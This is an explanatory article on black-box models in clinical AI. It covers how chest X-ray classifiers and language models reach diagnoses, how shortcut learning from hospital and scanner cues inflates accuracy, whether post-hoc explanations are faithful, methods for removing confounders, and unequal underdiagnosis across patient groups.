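# Black-box models in clinical AI: how their reasoning departs from clinical judgement, and whether explanations reveal it

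## What makes a clinical model a black box, and what would it mean to know its reasons?

A black-box model is a computer model that turns inputs into outputs in a way a person cannot follow, even with full access to its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. In medicine, the term covers most systems built with deep learning, in which a training program sets millions or billions of parameters by working through examples. Some are classifiers, which take in one type of data, such as an X-ray, and output a score for each of a few possible diagnoses. Others are language models, which take in text and produce more text, so a clinician can type in a case description and get back a diagnosis with reasons.

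A clinician who disagrees with a colleague can ask for the colleague's reasons, but a black-box model may provide only a number. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes how this makes it hard for the clinician to justify accepting the output, to notice when it stems from bias or a spurious cue, and to settle a disagreement with it on rational grounds.

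### From an X-ray to a probability

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues built CheXNet to detect pneumonia on frontal chest X-rays (*CheXNet*, 2017). The system is old, but its design is simple enough to follow from end to end. The software shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 brightness values, and standardises them. The values then pass through a network of 121 layers. A typical layer slides small grids of weights across the image, multiplies and adds at every position, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative results with zero. This produces new grids, called feature maps, which later layers process in the same way. The last layer reduces everything to one number, z, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z into the output, a probability of pneumonia between 0 and 1, such as 0.85.

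The weights came from training. Rajpurkar and colleagues started with a network that had already learned to sort everyday photographs, then trained it on 98,637 X-rays. Each X-ray carried a label, pneumonia or no pneumonia, which other software had extracted from the radiologist's written report. For every image the training program computed a penalty, or loss:

L = −w₊ · y · log p − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

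In this formula, y is 1 if the label is pneumonia and 0 if not, p is the network's output probability, and the two w's make the rarer pneumonia images count for more. The program then adjusted all the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowered the loss. The loss depends only on the label and the probability, so it is the same whether the network used the lungs or something else in the image to reach that probability. A network can therefore come to depend on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease.

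The usual measure of such a classifier is the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A version of CheXNet that covered 14 conditions reached an AUC of 0.768 for pneumonia. On a separate set of 420 images, the pneumonia detector agreed with four radiologists slightly better than they agreed with one another. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.435, while the radiologists averaged 0.387. Neither the AUC nor the F1 score shows what in the image the network responded to.

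### From a case description to a diagnosis with reasons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. Some layers move information between positions in the text, while others process each position separately. The model then produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

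Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave a short case to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they work. In the case, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. They asked which one other symptom the doctor should ask about. The model answered visual disturbances, then gave the rationale that the presentation strongly suggests preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, and that visual disturbances are a warning sign that it is becoming severe.

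A junior doctor might have given the same answer and reason, but the model produced its answer first and then generated the rationale the same way, one token at a time. The text alone does not establish that preeclampsia influenced the model's choice of "visual disturbances".

### Why the parameters do not supply a reason

A clinical model can be a black box even when its parameters are public. Google's MedGemma family, introduced in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), includes medical models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters that anyone can download. Reading the smaller model's parameters at one per second would take a person about 127 years, but a computer can reproduce any of its outputs in moments. According to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), a deep network is in this sense fully transparent, because it is a mathematical expression and every term is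 available. But nobody can, in general, restate that expression in terms of what it is about, which for a chest X-ray means lungs, fluid and infection.

A clinical model is a black box partly because nobody chose the values of its parameters. In conventional software, a programmer wrote each rule for a purpose and could in principle be asked about it. Developers of a learning system choose its architecture, learning procedure and data, but not the resulting parameter values (Zednik, *Solving the Black Box Problem*, 2019). Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies the company's models learn "arrive inscrutable to us". Investigators also cannot interpret the parameters one at a time, because they interact nonlinearly, so what a single weight contributes depends on the other weights and on the input image.

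The individual neurons in a network do not correspond to single concepts either. Lindsey and colleagues point out that an artificial neuron typically contributes to several unrelated functions, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A neuron that responds to pneumonia will usually respond to several other things too, and the representation of pneumonia will be spread over many neurons.

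Zednik adds that a model's opacity depends on who is trying to understand it. An engineer who wants to repair a model may be satisfied with an account of its internal variables, but few people in a hospital would be satisfied with a complete list of its weights. A clinician needs an account in terms of findings and diseases, and a regulator may need something else.

There are two remedies in principle. The first is an inherently interpretable model, whose computation is simple or structured enough to be read as its explanation, such as a short decision tree or a sum of points for age, temperature and breathing rate. The second is a post-hoc explanation, which leaves the black-box model unchanged and uses a separate step after training to account for its output. CheXNet came with a post-hoc explanation in the form of a heatmap, or saliency map, which is a coloured overlay on the X-ray that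 marks the areas a method scores as important to the output.

### What clinicians do, and what a model's "reasoning" can mean

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle. The clinician gathers information from the history, examination and tests, lists candidate diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), and revises the probability of each as findings come in. When one or two candidates remain, the clinician checks whether the leading one accounts for the signs and symptoms and fits the patient's physiology and risk factors. This check relies largely on knowledge of disease mechanisms. Pneumonia fills air spaces in the lung with fluid and inflammatory cells, so a clinician expects a cough and probably a fever, and their absence counts against the diagnosis even when the X-ray is consistent with it.

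Much of this happens fast. Expert radiologists can pick out an abnormal image in about a quarter of a second, before they begin a detailed search, according to eye-tracking research reviewed in *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*. Experts rely mostly on such pattern recognition and test hypotheses deliberately when a case is unfamiliar or ambiguous, according to *Exploring tutor perceptions and current practices in facilitating diagnostic reasoning*. CheXNet, which had no patient history or side view, performs at most part of this process.

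Clinical reasoning is also a less precise standard than it sounds. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo note in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) that medical educators have no agreed definition of it. Human experts also often give explanations that do not match the mental process behind their judgement, and Hatherley and colleagues base part of their argument on this point.

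A model's "reasoning" can mean two things without implying anything like thought: which parts of the input change the output, and which internal steps produce it. An outsider can investigate the first by changing the input. If the pregnant patient's blood pressure is changed to 118/76 and the answer stays the same, the raised pressure was not necessary for that answer. The internal steps are harder to study. Lindsey and colleagues built a stand-in for the model out of 30 million "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognisable topic, and traced which ones contributed to the answer. Features for preeclampsia were active although the case description never uses the word. Pregnancy contributed most to them, then blood pressure, and the other findings less. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model, its top answer changed to decreased appetite,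 which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, the main alternative diagnosis. So preeclampsia did help to produce the original answer, and the written rationale was accurate on that point. This was one textbook case, though, and the researchers report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The suppression step matters because information can be present inside a model without shaping its output. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 400 patient vignettes, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. The model's answers flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45%, but a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. That AUC probably overstates how well the model's internal activity distinguishes hazards. Physicians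 had written 132 of the 144 hazard vignettes, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a classifier that recognised only the source of a vignette would already reach about 0.83. There is still a wide gap between what the classifier could detect and what the model flagged, and it proved hard to close. The most successful intervention corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but spoiled 4 of the 65 correct detections. Treating a hazard detected in the model's internal activity as the reason for its answer would therefore often have been wrong.

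More recent work has found internal representations that do affect the output. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, used hospital discharge notes to locate internal directions for 17 groups of disease in eleven open models. Strengthening those directions changed the models' answers, and in one family of models it added between one and two correct diagnoses per hundred cases. But the groups are as broad as "diseases of the circulatory system", so locating these directions falls far short of explaining why a model gave one patient a particular diagnosis.

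### Right, plausible, faithful

Discussions of explanation in medicine often fail to separate whether a model's answer is right, whether its explanation is plausible (it convinces a human reader), and whether its explanation is faithful (it reflects what produced the output). *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on language-processing models, argues for keeping plausibility and faithfulness apart. The distinction was already in use before the paper, and the argument also applies to models that process images.

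An invented case shows how independent the questions are. A classifier gives a high probability of pneumonia for an X-ray with a grey shadow low in the left lung. A technician placed a metal letter in the corner of the film to mark the patient's left side. One hospital with many pneumonia patients uses letters of an unusual shape, so the letter predicts a pneumonia label in the training data. A heatmap accompanies the classifier's output.

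| What the model used | What the heatmap marks | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shadow | The shadow | Yes | Yes |
| The letter | The letter | No | Yes |
| The letter | The shadow | Yes | No |
| The shadow | The letter | No | No |

Each row can occur with a right or a wrong answer, because the shadow may be pneumonia or an old scar, so there are eight possible combinations. If the model used the letter and the heatmap marks the shadow, the heatmap is a rationalisation, a plausible but false account of how the model produced its output. A radiologist would see the colour over the shadow, agree with it, and trust the model more. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that this may be the worst case when decisions are serious. A faithful but implausible heatmap, with its colour over the letter, would have exposed the fault.

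Asking clinicians whether an explanation looks sensible therefore cannot test its faithfulness, and neither can measuring whether they perform better with it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn from the highlights which answers to trust, and so perform better, but none of the highlights would show what the model had used to reach its answer.

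Faithfulness is hard to test properly because nobody can observe a model's true reasoning and compare an explanation with it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers' tests rely on a few assumptions: that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model makes similar decisions on similar cases only if its reasoning about them is similar, and that the parts of an input contribute independently, some more than others. These assumptions are questionable. For example, two classifiers can agree on every X-ray in a test set even though one responds to the shadow and the other to the letter.

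Jacovi and Goldberg also reject the idea that an explanation is either faithful or not. Any explanation that a person can understand is an approximation, and the information it leaves out will matter for some inputs, so anyone who looks for a counterexample to a method will find one. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks and for which kinds of input. A heatmap method, for example, might be good enough for large collections of fluid around the lung but useless for faint nodules. They hold inherently interpretable models to the same standard, because calling a model interpretable is a claim that could be wrong. They cite attention, a component of language models that some researchers had presented as a built-in explanation until others cast doubt on its faithfulness.

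Critics of post-hoc explanations argue that an approximate explanation can mislead clinicians precisely when it is most convincing, and some want inherently interpretable models instead. Defenders, including Hatherley and colleagues, reply that an imperfect explanation can still help clinicians predict what a model will do and catch some of its errors. Others would base trust mainly on evidence that a model performs reliably, whether or not anyone can explain its individual outputs.

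## Why do accurate models learn cues that a clinician would reject?

A network trained to detect pneumonia can instead learn to recognise the metal letter on a hospital's X-rays, even if its software has no bugs, because recognising the letter can also lower its prediction error.

### How training rewards a shortcut

Suppose two hospitals each supply 5,000 chest X-rays. Pneumonia appears in 30% of hospital A's X-rays and 2% of hospital B's, so the pooled collection has 1,600 X-rays with pneumonia and 8,400 without. The hospitals use metal letters of different shapes.

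A network that has learned nothing about the images does best by giving every X-ray the same probability of pneumonia, 16%, which results in an average loss of 0.44 (with both w's in the loss formula set to 1). A network that recognises only the letter can output 30% for hospital A and 2% for hospital B, which lowers the loss to 0.35. Training will therefore strengthen the response to the letter, just as it would strengthen a response to fluid in the lungs.

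The letter is also easier to learn than the signs of pneumonia, which vary in position, size and density. The letter looks nearly the same in every film and usually sits near a corner, so thousands of examples push the same weights in the same direction. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, write that models "quickly pick up" such correlations, although their experiments examined trained models and did not measure what each one learned first.

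The letter still helps once the network can also read the lungs. The odds of pneumonia are 30 to 70 at hospital A and 2 to 98 at hospital B, about 21 times lower. If two films show the same faint shadow, the network therefore makes smaller errors on average by giving the film from hospital A a much higher probability of pneumonia. Clinicians also consider how common a disease is where they work, but they can revise that estimate when they move to another hospital, while the network keeps responding to the shape of the letter.

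Developers usually test a network on images that they set aside at random from the same collection, and there the letter works just as well. To work out the AUC, take a random X-ray with pneumonia and a random one without. The first comes from hospital A with probability 1,500/1,600, or 0.94, and the second comes from hospital B with probability 4,900/8,400, or 0.58. A rule that reads only the letter ranks the pair correctly when both of these hold, which happens 54.7% of the time. In another 42.7% of pairs both X-rays come from the same hospital and tie, and a tie counts as half:

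AUC = 0.547 + 0.427/2 ≈ 0.76

Within each hospital, every X-ray gets the same score, so all pairs tie and the AUC is 0.50. The rule therefore appears to perform moderately well on the pooled data but is useless to the doctors at both hospitals.

The standard remedy is external validation, testing a model on patients from places or times not used to build it. This is still uncommon. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pre-trained models to medical images, and could confirm independent external validation in only 173 (24.5%).

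### Pneumonia across three hospital systems

The best-known real case closely resembles this invented one. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. Of their 158,323 X-rays, they kept 3,807 from Indiana for external validation. The share labelled "pneumonia" was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

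The network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images pooled from the two. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, about the same as networks trained and tested at just one of these hospitals (0.802 and 0.750). Pooling barely helped it tell sick from healthy patients within a hospital, so most of the jump to 0.931 probably came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking the images by hospital alone would have scored 0.861. The network's AUC on images from Indiana was 0.815, well below 0.931 but no worse than the single-hospital networks scored there.

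To vary the cue directly, Zech and colleagues then drew five training sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had half its patients from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
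| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When a patient's hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on patients from its training hospitals and patients from Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored on patients from its training hospitals, and the gap between those scores and its Indiana scores was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its AUCs are imprecise (the 0.641 could plausibly be anything from 0.55 to 0.73), and it is clearer that performance dropped there than by how much.

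The network did very well on new images as long as they came from the same hospitals, so this is different from ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and does badly on any new ones.

Removing the metal letters would not have solved the problem. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, correctly classified more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The letters strongly influenced its predictions, but when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Differences in equipment, processing or file compression probably leave traces across the whole image.

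Training at a single hospital would not necessarily have helped either. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

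Some of the difference between the hospitals came from labelling rather than disease. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. A network that learned to recognise Mount Sinai images was therefore partly learning that labelling standard.

### Hip fractures and the circumstances of the scan

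A network may be able to identify a hospital or scanner without relying on it for diagnosis. Several members of the same team tested reliance more directly in hip X-rays, in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019). They collected 23,602 images from 9,024 patients, and 3% of the images showed a fracture. Their networks detected fractures from the image alone with an AUC of 0.78. The networks also identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, and whether the doctor had ordered the scan as a priority with an AUC of 0.79.

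The researchers left the fracture model unchanged and altered the test set. They compared the fracture images with fracture-free images from increasingly similar patients and circumstances:

| What the two groups had in common | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also hospital factors, such as scanner and order priority | 0.52 |

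An AUC of 0.52 is indistinguishable from guessing, so nearly all of this model's apparent skill came from patient characteristics and how the hospital had handled the case. But the result does not hold for every fracture model. Badgeley and colleagues tested another group's hip-fracture model the same way, and its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on. A model that detects fractures that well may gain little accuracy from cues about the patient or their care.

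A shortcut of this kind can mislead a clinician even in the hospital where it works. A doctor who knows that the patient has fallen may treat a high score as additional evidence, even though the score already reflects signs of the fall. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this double counting by combining the model's output with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from the image and patient data together. The loss was small, and the simulation involved no real doctors.

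### Traces of earlier care

Some shortcuts exist because a clinician has already made the diagnosis. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air around it, by inserting a chest drain, and Zech and colleagues note that drains frequently appear in the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax. A model may rely on the drain because a tube is easier to detect than a thin rim of air. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied this problem in 2020. An overall score can hide it. In an invented example, 80 of 100 patients with a pneumothorax already have a drain, and a classifier detects the condition in 76 of those 80 but in only 8 of the 20 without a drain. Its sensitivity, the share of cases it detects, is 84% overall but 40% among the untreated patients, who are the ones a doctor needs help finding.

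External validation may not reveal a model's reliance on drains, because other hospitals use them too. Zech and colleagues point out that a model exploiting common medical practice may generalise well and still have little clinical use.

Skin images carry similar traces. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a mole that worries them, and in 2019 Winkler and colleagues examined how such markings affect a classifier. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* notes that markings beside benign moles led a model to rate several as more suspicious, and that its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared, fell significantly.

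A cue can also make a cancer look harmless, which is more dangerous. In a widely used public archive of skin images, coloured calibration patches appear beside 46% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, trained a standard network on the archive and then inserted patches into 361 test images of cancers, without covering the lesion. The share of cancers the network detected fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. When they filled the same areas with artificial skin instead, detection no longer fell sharply, so the patches had caused the errors.

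In 2024, Hill and colleagues trained networks on a deliberately absurd task, predicting from knee X-rays whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that the bean predictions were moderately accurate and came with spurious heatmaps. A knee X-ray doesn't show whether a patient eats beans, but diet presumably varies with things that do affect the image, such as the patient's build or the clinic that took it. If the target had been more plausible, such as a future disease, the same accuracy might have been mistaken for a discovery.

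### COVID-19 and the search for the cue

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers collected X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reconstructed such a collection in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). The 408 positive images came from an online repository of images taken from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. A network trained on this collection did very well on new images from the same sources, but its performance fell by half on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

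A drop like this can have other causes. The published images might show more severe disease, for example, so DeGrave and colleagues repeated the Spanish test and counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They also tried simpler networks. The gap remained in both cases.

They then tried to identify the cues. Heatmaps marked parts of the lungs, but also the letters that indicate left and right, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image. They also trained generative networks to make a negative X-ray resemble the positive collection, and the reverse. These networks altered the lungs in ways that matched real signs of COVID-19, but they also added or removed letters and changed the image borders.

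Neither method proved that the classifier depended on those features, so the researchers edited the X-rays by hand. When they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, the classifier's predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted towards the label that usually went with each letter, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image, which imitated how patients were positioned in the positive collection, also raised the odds.

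The researchers trained another network on a second collection, in which the positive and negative images came from the same Spanish region, and it failed in the same way when tested on images from elsewhere. They found that some cues, including differences in how patients were positioned, worked in both collections. Shortcuts may therefore also account for part of the performance that remained in external validation.

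Some cues affect the whole image, so editing one region cannot remove them. Zhang and colleagues suspected that models were using two such cues, contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings. They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays, altered the contrast or sharpness of half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Because the X-rays showed no disease, these "detectives" could learn only the alteration. The researchers then applied them to COVID-19 collections. On COVIDx, a popular public collection, the sharpness detective separated infected from uninfected patients with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective with 0.81. On three collections that medical professionals had assembled, both scored close to 0.5, which is chance.

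A diagnostic network trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on images from that collection but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three other collections. A network trained on data from Henry Ford Health, where positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals over the same months, scored 0.78 on its own collection and 0.75 to 0.79 on the others. Choosing between the two by their internal scores would have favoured the COVIDx network, which performed worse on outside images.

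### Medical centres in pathology models

Newer and larger models also have this problem. Pathology foundation models are networks trained on very large numbers of microscope images of tissue, mostly without diagnostic labels. They convert each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other developers use as the input to small classifiers. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so the embedding can contain information about the laboratory as well as the disease, and every classifier that uses the embedding receives both.

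de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, devised a robustness index to measure the balance between the two. Their test set had 2,000 small tissue images from five cancers and five medical centres. For each image i they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings, its neighbours j, and counted how many shared its cancer type y and how many shared its centre c:

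R = Σᵢ Σⱼ [yⱼ = yᵢ] / Σᵢ Σⱼ [cⱼ = cᵢ]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If an image shares its cancer type with 30 of its neighbours on average, and its centre with 40, the index is 30/40, or 0.75. A value above 1 means cancer type shapes the embeddings more than the centre does.

Of the ten models that de Jong and colleagues tested, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. Its predecessor, Virchow, scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the medical centre correctly 99.3% of the time, but the cancer only 83% of the time.

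Kömen and colleagues extended this approach in PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that PathoROB's robustness scores for 20 models ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and that no model was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher. PathoROB uses a different scale from the original index, so a model that scores 0.86 on PathoROB is not necessarily less robust than one that scores 0.93 on the original index.

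### Encoding a cue and using it

Decoding a cue from a model's internals does not prove that the model uses it. Basu and colleagues' language model, for example, failed to flag hazards that could be decoded from its internals. Similarly, if a classifier can identify the medical centre from an embedding, the embedding contains that information, but a different classifier trained on the same embedding to diagnose cancer may give it little or no weight.

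Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven pathology models on prostate tissue from nine patients, with one slide each. HistoEncoder's embeddings identified the source slide most reliably, with 90.3% accuracy compared with 11.1% by chance. HistoEncoder was also the best at grading cancer on slides it had not seen, with 59.7% accuracy, while Virchow2, which encoded this confounder less strongly, managed 47.2%. HistoEncoder had trained specifically on prostate tissue, which may explain its advantage, and nine slides are very few. Even so, choosing the model that encoded the slide least would not have identified the best grader in this test.

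Detecting what a model encodes is also difficult. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, applied 13 detection methods to chest X-ray embeddings from seven image-processing networks and found signs of patients' sex, age and race in all seven. But the methods often disagreed, and three of them also gave false positives every time on artificial data with no such signal. Of the other ten, between three and five detected sex. Finding signs of race in the embeddings does not establish whether networks use that information in diagnosis, or whom that would harm.

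Only a model's outputs can show that it uses a cue. De Jong and colleagues examined the errors of a classifier that assigns each tissue image the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. If the medical centre had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer should have come from the same centre as the image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did. The centre therefore contributed to those errors, at least for this simple type of classifier.

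Editing the image is a more direct test. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that adds a chosen finding to a real chest X-ray and leaves most of the anatomy unchanged. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. The researchers tested several current models on edited images, and in every model, adding one finding changed the predicted probabilities of others. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, could change the prediction for a hernia. Even Ark+, the least affected model, rated every other finding as more likely when a lung mass was added.

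Some of these changes are reasonable. Heart failure often causes both an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, and a doctor who sees one will look for the other. The editing tool also enlarged the heart in many images when the researchers had asked for a different change. The hernia predictions are hard to explain this way, though, and Cooke and colleagues suspect the models have partly learned to recognise patients who are sicker in general.

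Another way to test for shortcuts is to cover parts of an image, but this can miss a cue that lies in the same place as the disease. *Mask of Truth* used this method and reports strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. The AUCs for detecting glaucoma in photographs of the eye showed no sign of shortcuts, but the researchers warn that a model may respond to the right region but the wrong feature in it.

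### Removing a known confounder

If developers know the confounder, they can try to remove its influence. The simplest method is to rebalance the training data by repeating the rarer combinations, such as healthy patients from hospital A and sick ones from hospital B, until the hospital no longer predicts the disease.

Adversarial training changes the loss instead. A second classifier tries to identify the confounder from the network's internal representation, and training minimises

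L = L(disease) − λ · L(confounder)

The minus sign lowers the network's loss when the second classifier does badly, and λ sets how much this matters compared with getting the diagnosis right. A third approach, disentanglement, splits the representation into one part for the disease and one for the confounder. It penalises any statistical dependence between them, measured for example by distance correlation, which is zero only when the parts are independent.

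Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared these methods on two medical tasks. In the first, the network had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the researchers chose training images in which the patient's sex predicted the answer 95% of the time. In the second, it had to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut instead of sex. They then tested the networks on images in which the relationship was reversed, so the shortcut gave the wrong answer. They also measured how accurately a simple classifier could still identify the patient's sex or the filter from the part of the representation used for diagnosis. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

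| Method | Lung fluid: AUC | Sex still readable | Drusen: AUC | Filter still readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |

Without any correction, the lung-fluid network did slightly worse than guessing on the reversed images. Rebalancing recovered most of the lost performance, and combining it with distance correlation worked best overall. The eye scans also show that a network can encode a cue without relying on it to the same degree. After rebalancing, the filter was almost as readable as before (80% against 84%), yet the AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.90. A developer who checked only whether the filter was still readable would have concluded that rebalancing had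 done little.

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) gave ten existing pathology models additional training to make them less sensitive to staining and scanners. The researchers work at Waiv, which has released two of the resulting models. The average PathoROB score rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and most results on other pathology benchmarks also improved. In one test on lymph-node images from five Dutch centres, Phikon-v2's embeddings originally grouped by centre and not by whether cancer was present. The additional training reversed this, although it included none of the five centres. The improvement was uneven, however, and the older Phikon model reached only 0.63 on average and 0.24 on the Dutch images.

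Other corrections have also been incomplete. Kömen and colleagues standardised stain colours and statistically adjusted the embeddings, but performance still dropped between medical centres, according to Ebbert and Della Corte. Nauta and colleagues replaced the coloured patches in their training images with artificial skin and retrained the network. Inserting patches into cancer images still lowered the share of cancers detected from 83.9% to 51.2%. The new training images contained no patches, so the retrained network could not have learned to associate them with benign lesions. The researchers suggest that its output may have become unreliable because the patches were unfamiliar.

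Cooke and colleagues retrained a chest X-ray model on a mixture of real and edited images. Its AUC improved for five of six findings in external testing, and it confused findings with one another much less. But each edited image had only one added finding, and the retraining introduced a weaker error in the opposite direction, with the model tending to underestimate other findings when one was present.

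Rebalancing, adversarial training and disentanglement, as Müller and Berens applied them, require training images labelled for the confounder, so someone must already have thought of it. At Mount Sinai, nobody noticed the reversed images until a network had used the difference in its predictions. These methods also need exceptions to the pattern, such as healthy patients from a hospital where most patients are sick. The early COVID-19 collections had no such exceptions, because every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another.

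## When a model departs from clinical judgement, who is harmed and who is helped?

A shortcut can lower a model's accuracy at a new hospital. If the cue varies with age, sex, race or income, the model may also make more mistakes about some patients than others, and a high overall AUC will hide this. But a model may disagree with clinicians because it responds to something they miss.

Training data can lead to unequal errors across patient groups in three main ways. The data may include few patients from a group, the label may be a poor measure of what patients need, or the model may use demographic traits as shortcuts.

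### Groups with few examples

Training minimises the average loss over all images, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose a group supplies 5% of the images. A cue that lowers the loss on those images by 0.10 lowers the overall average by 0.005. A cue that lowers the loss on the other 95% by 0.01 lowers the overall average by 0.0095, almost twice as much.

When a model does worse on patients unlike those in its training data, marginalised groups usually bear most of the harm, according to *The Case for Local AI Development*. The paper discusses this problem in software that checks the chest X-rays of former miners in southern Africa for tuberculosis and silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling silica dust.

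### False reassurance on chest X-rays

A group can also fare badly when it has plenty of examples. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks with the same 121-layer design as CheXNet on collections from a Boston hospital, Stanford Hospital and the NIH, and on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). They examined the label "no finding", which means that an X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. The underdiagnosis rate for a group g is

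P(model outputs "no finding" | patient belongs to g and has a finding)

On the Boston images, the network wrongly cleared patients more often if they were female, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The error was often more frequent still for patients in more than one of these groups. For example, the network wrongly cleared Hispanic women more often than white women. A shortage of images of women does not explain the result for them, since they supplied 48% of the images.

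The NIH images showed a different pattern, with the highest rates among men and patients over 80. That may be partly chance, because the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80. The NIH also admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

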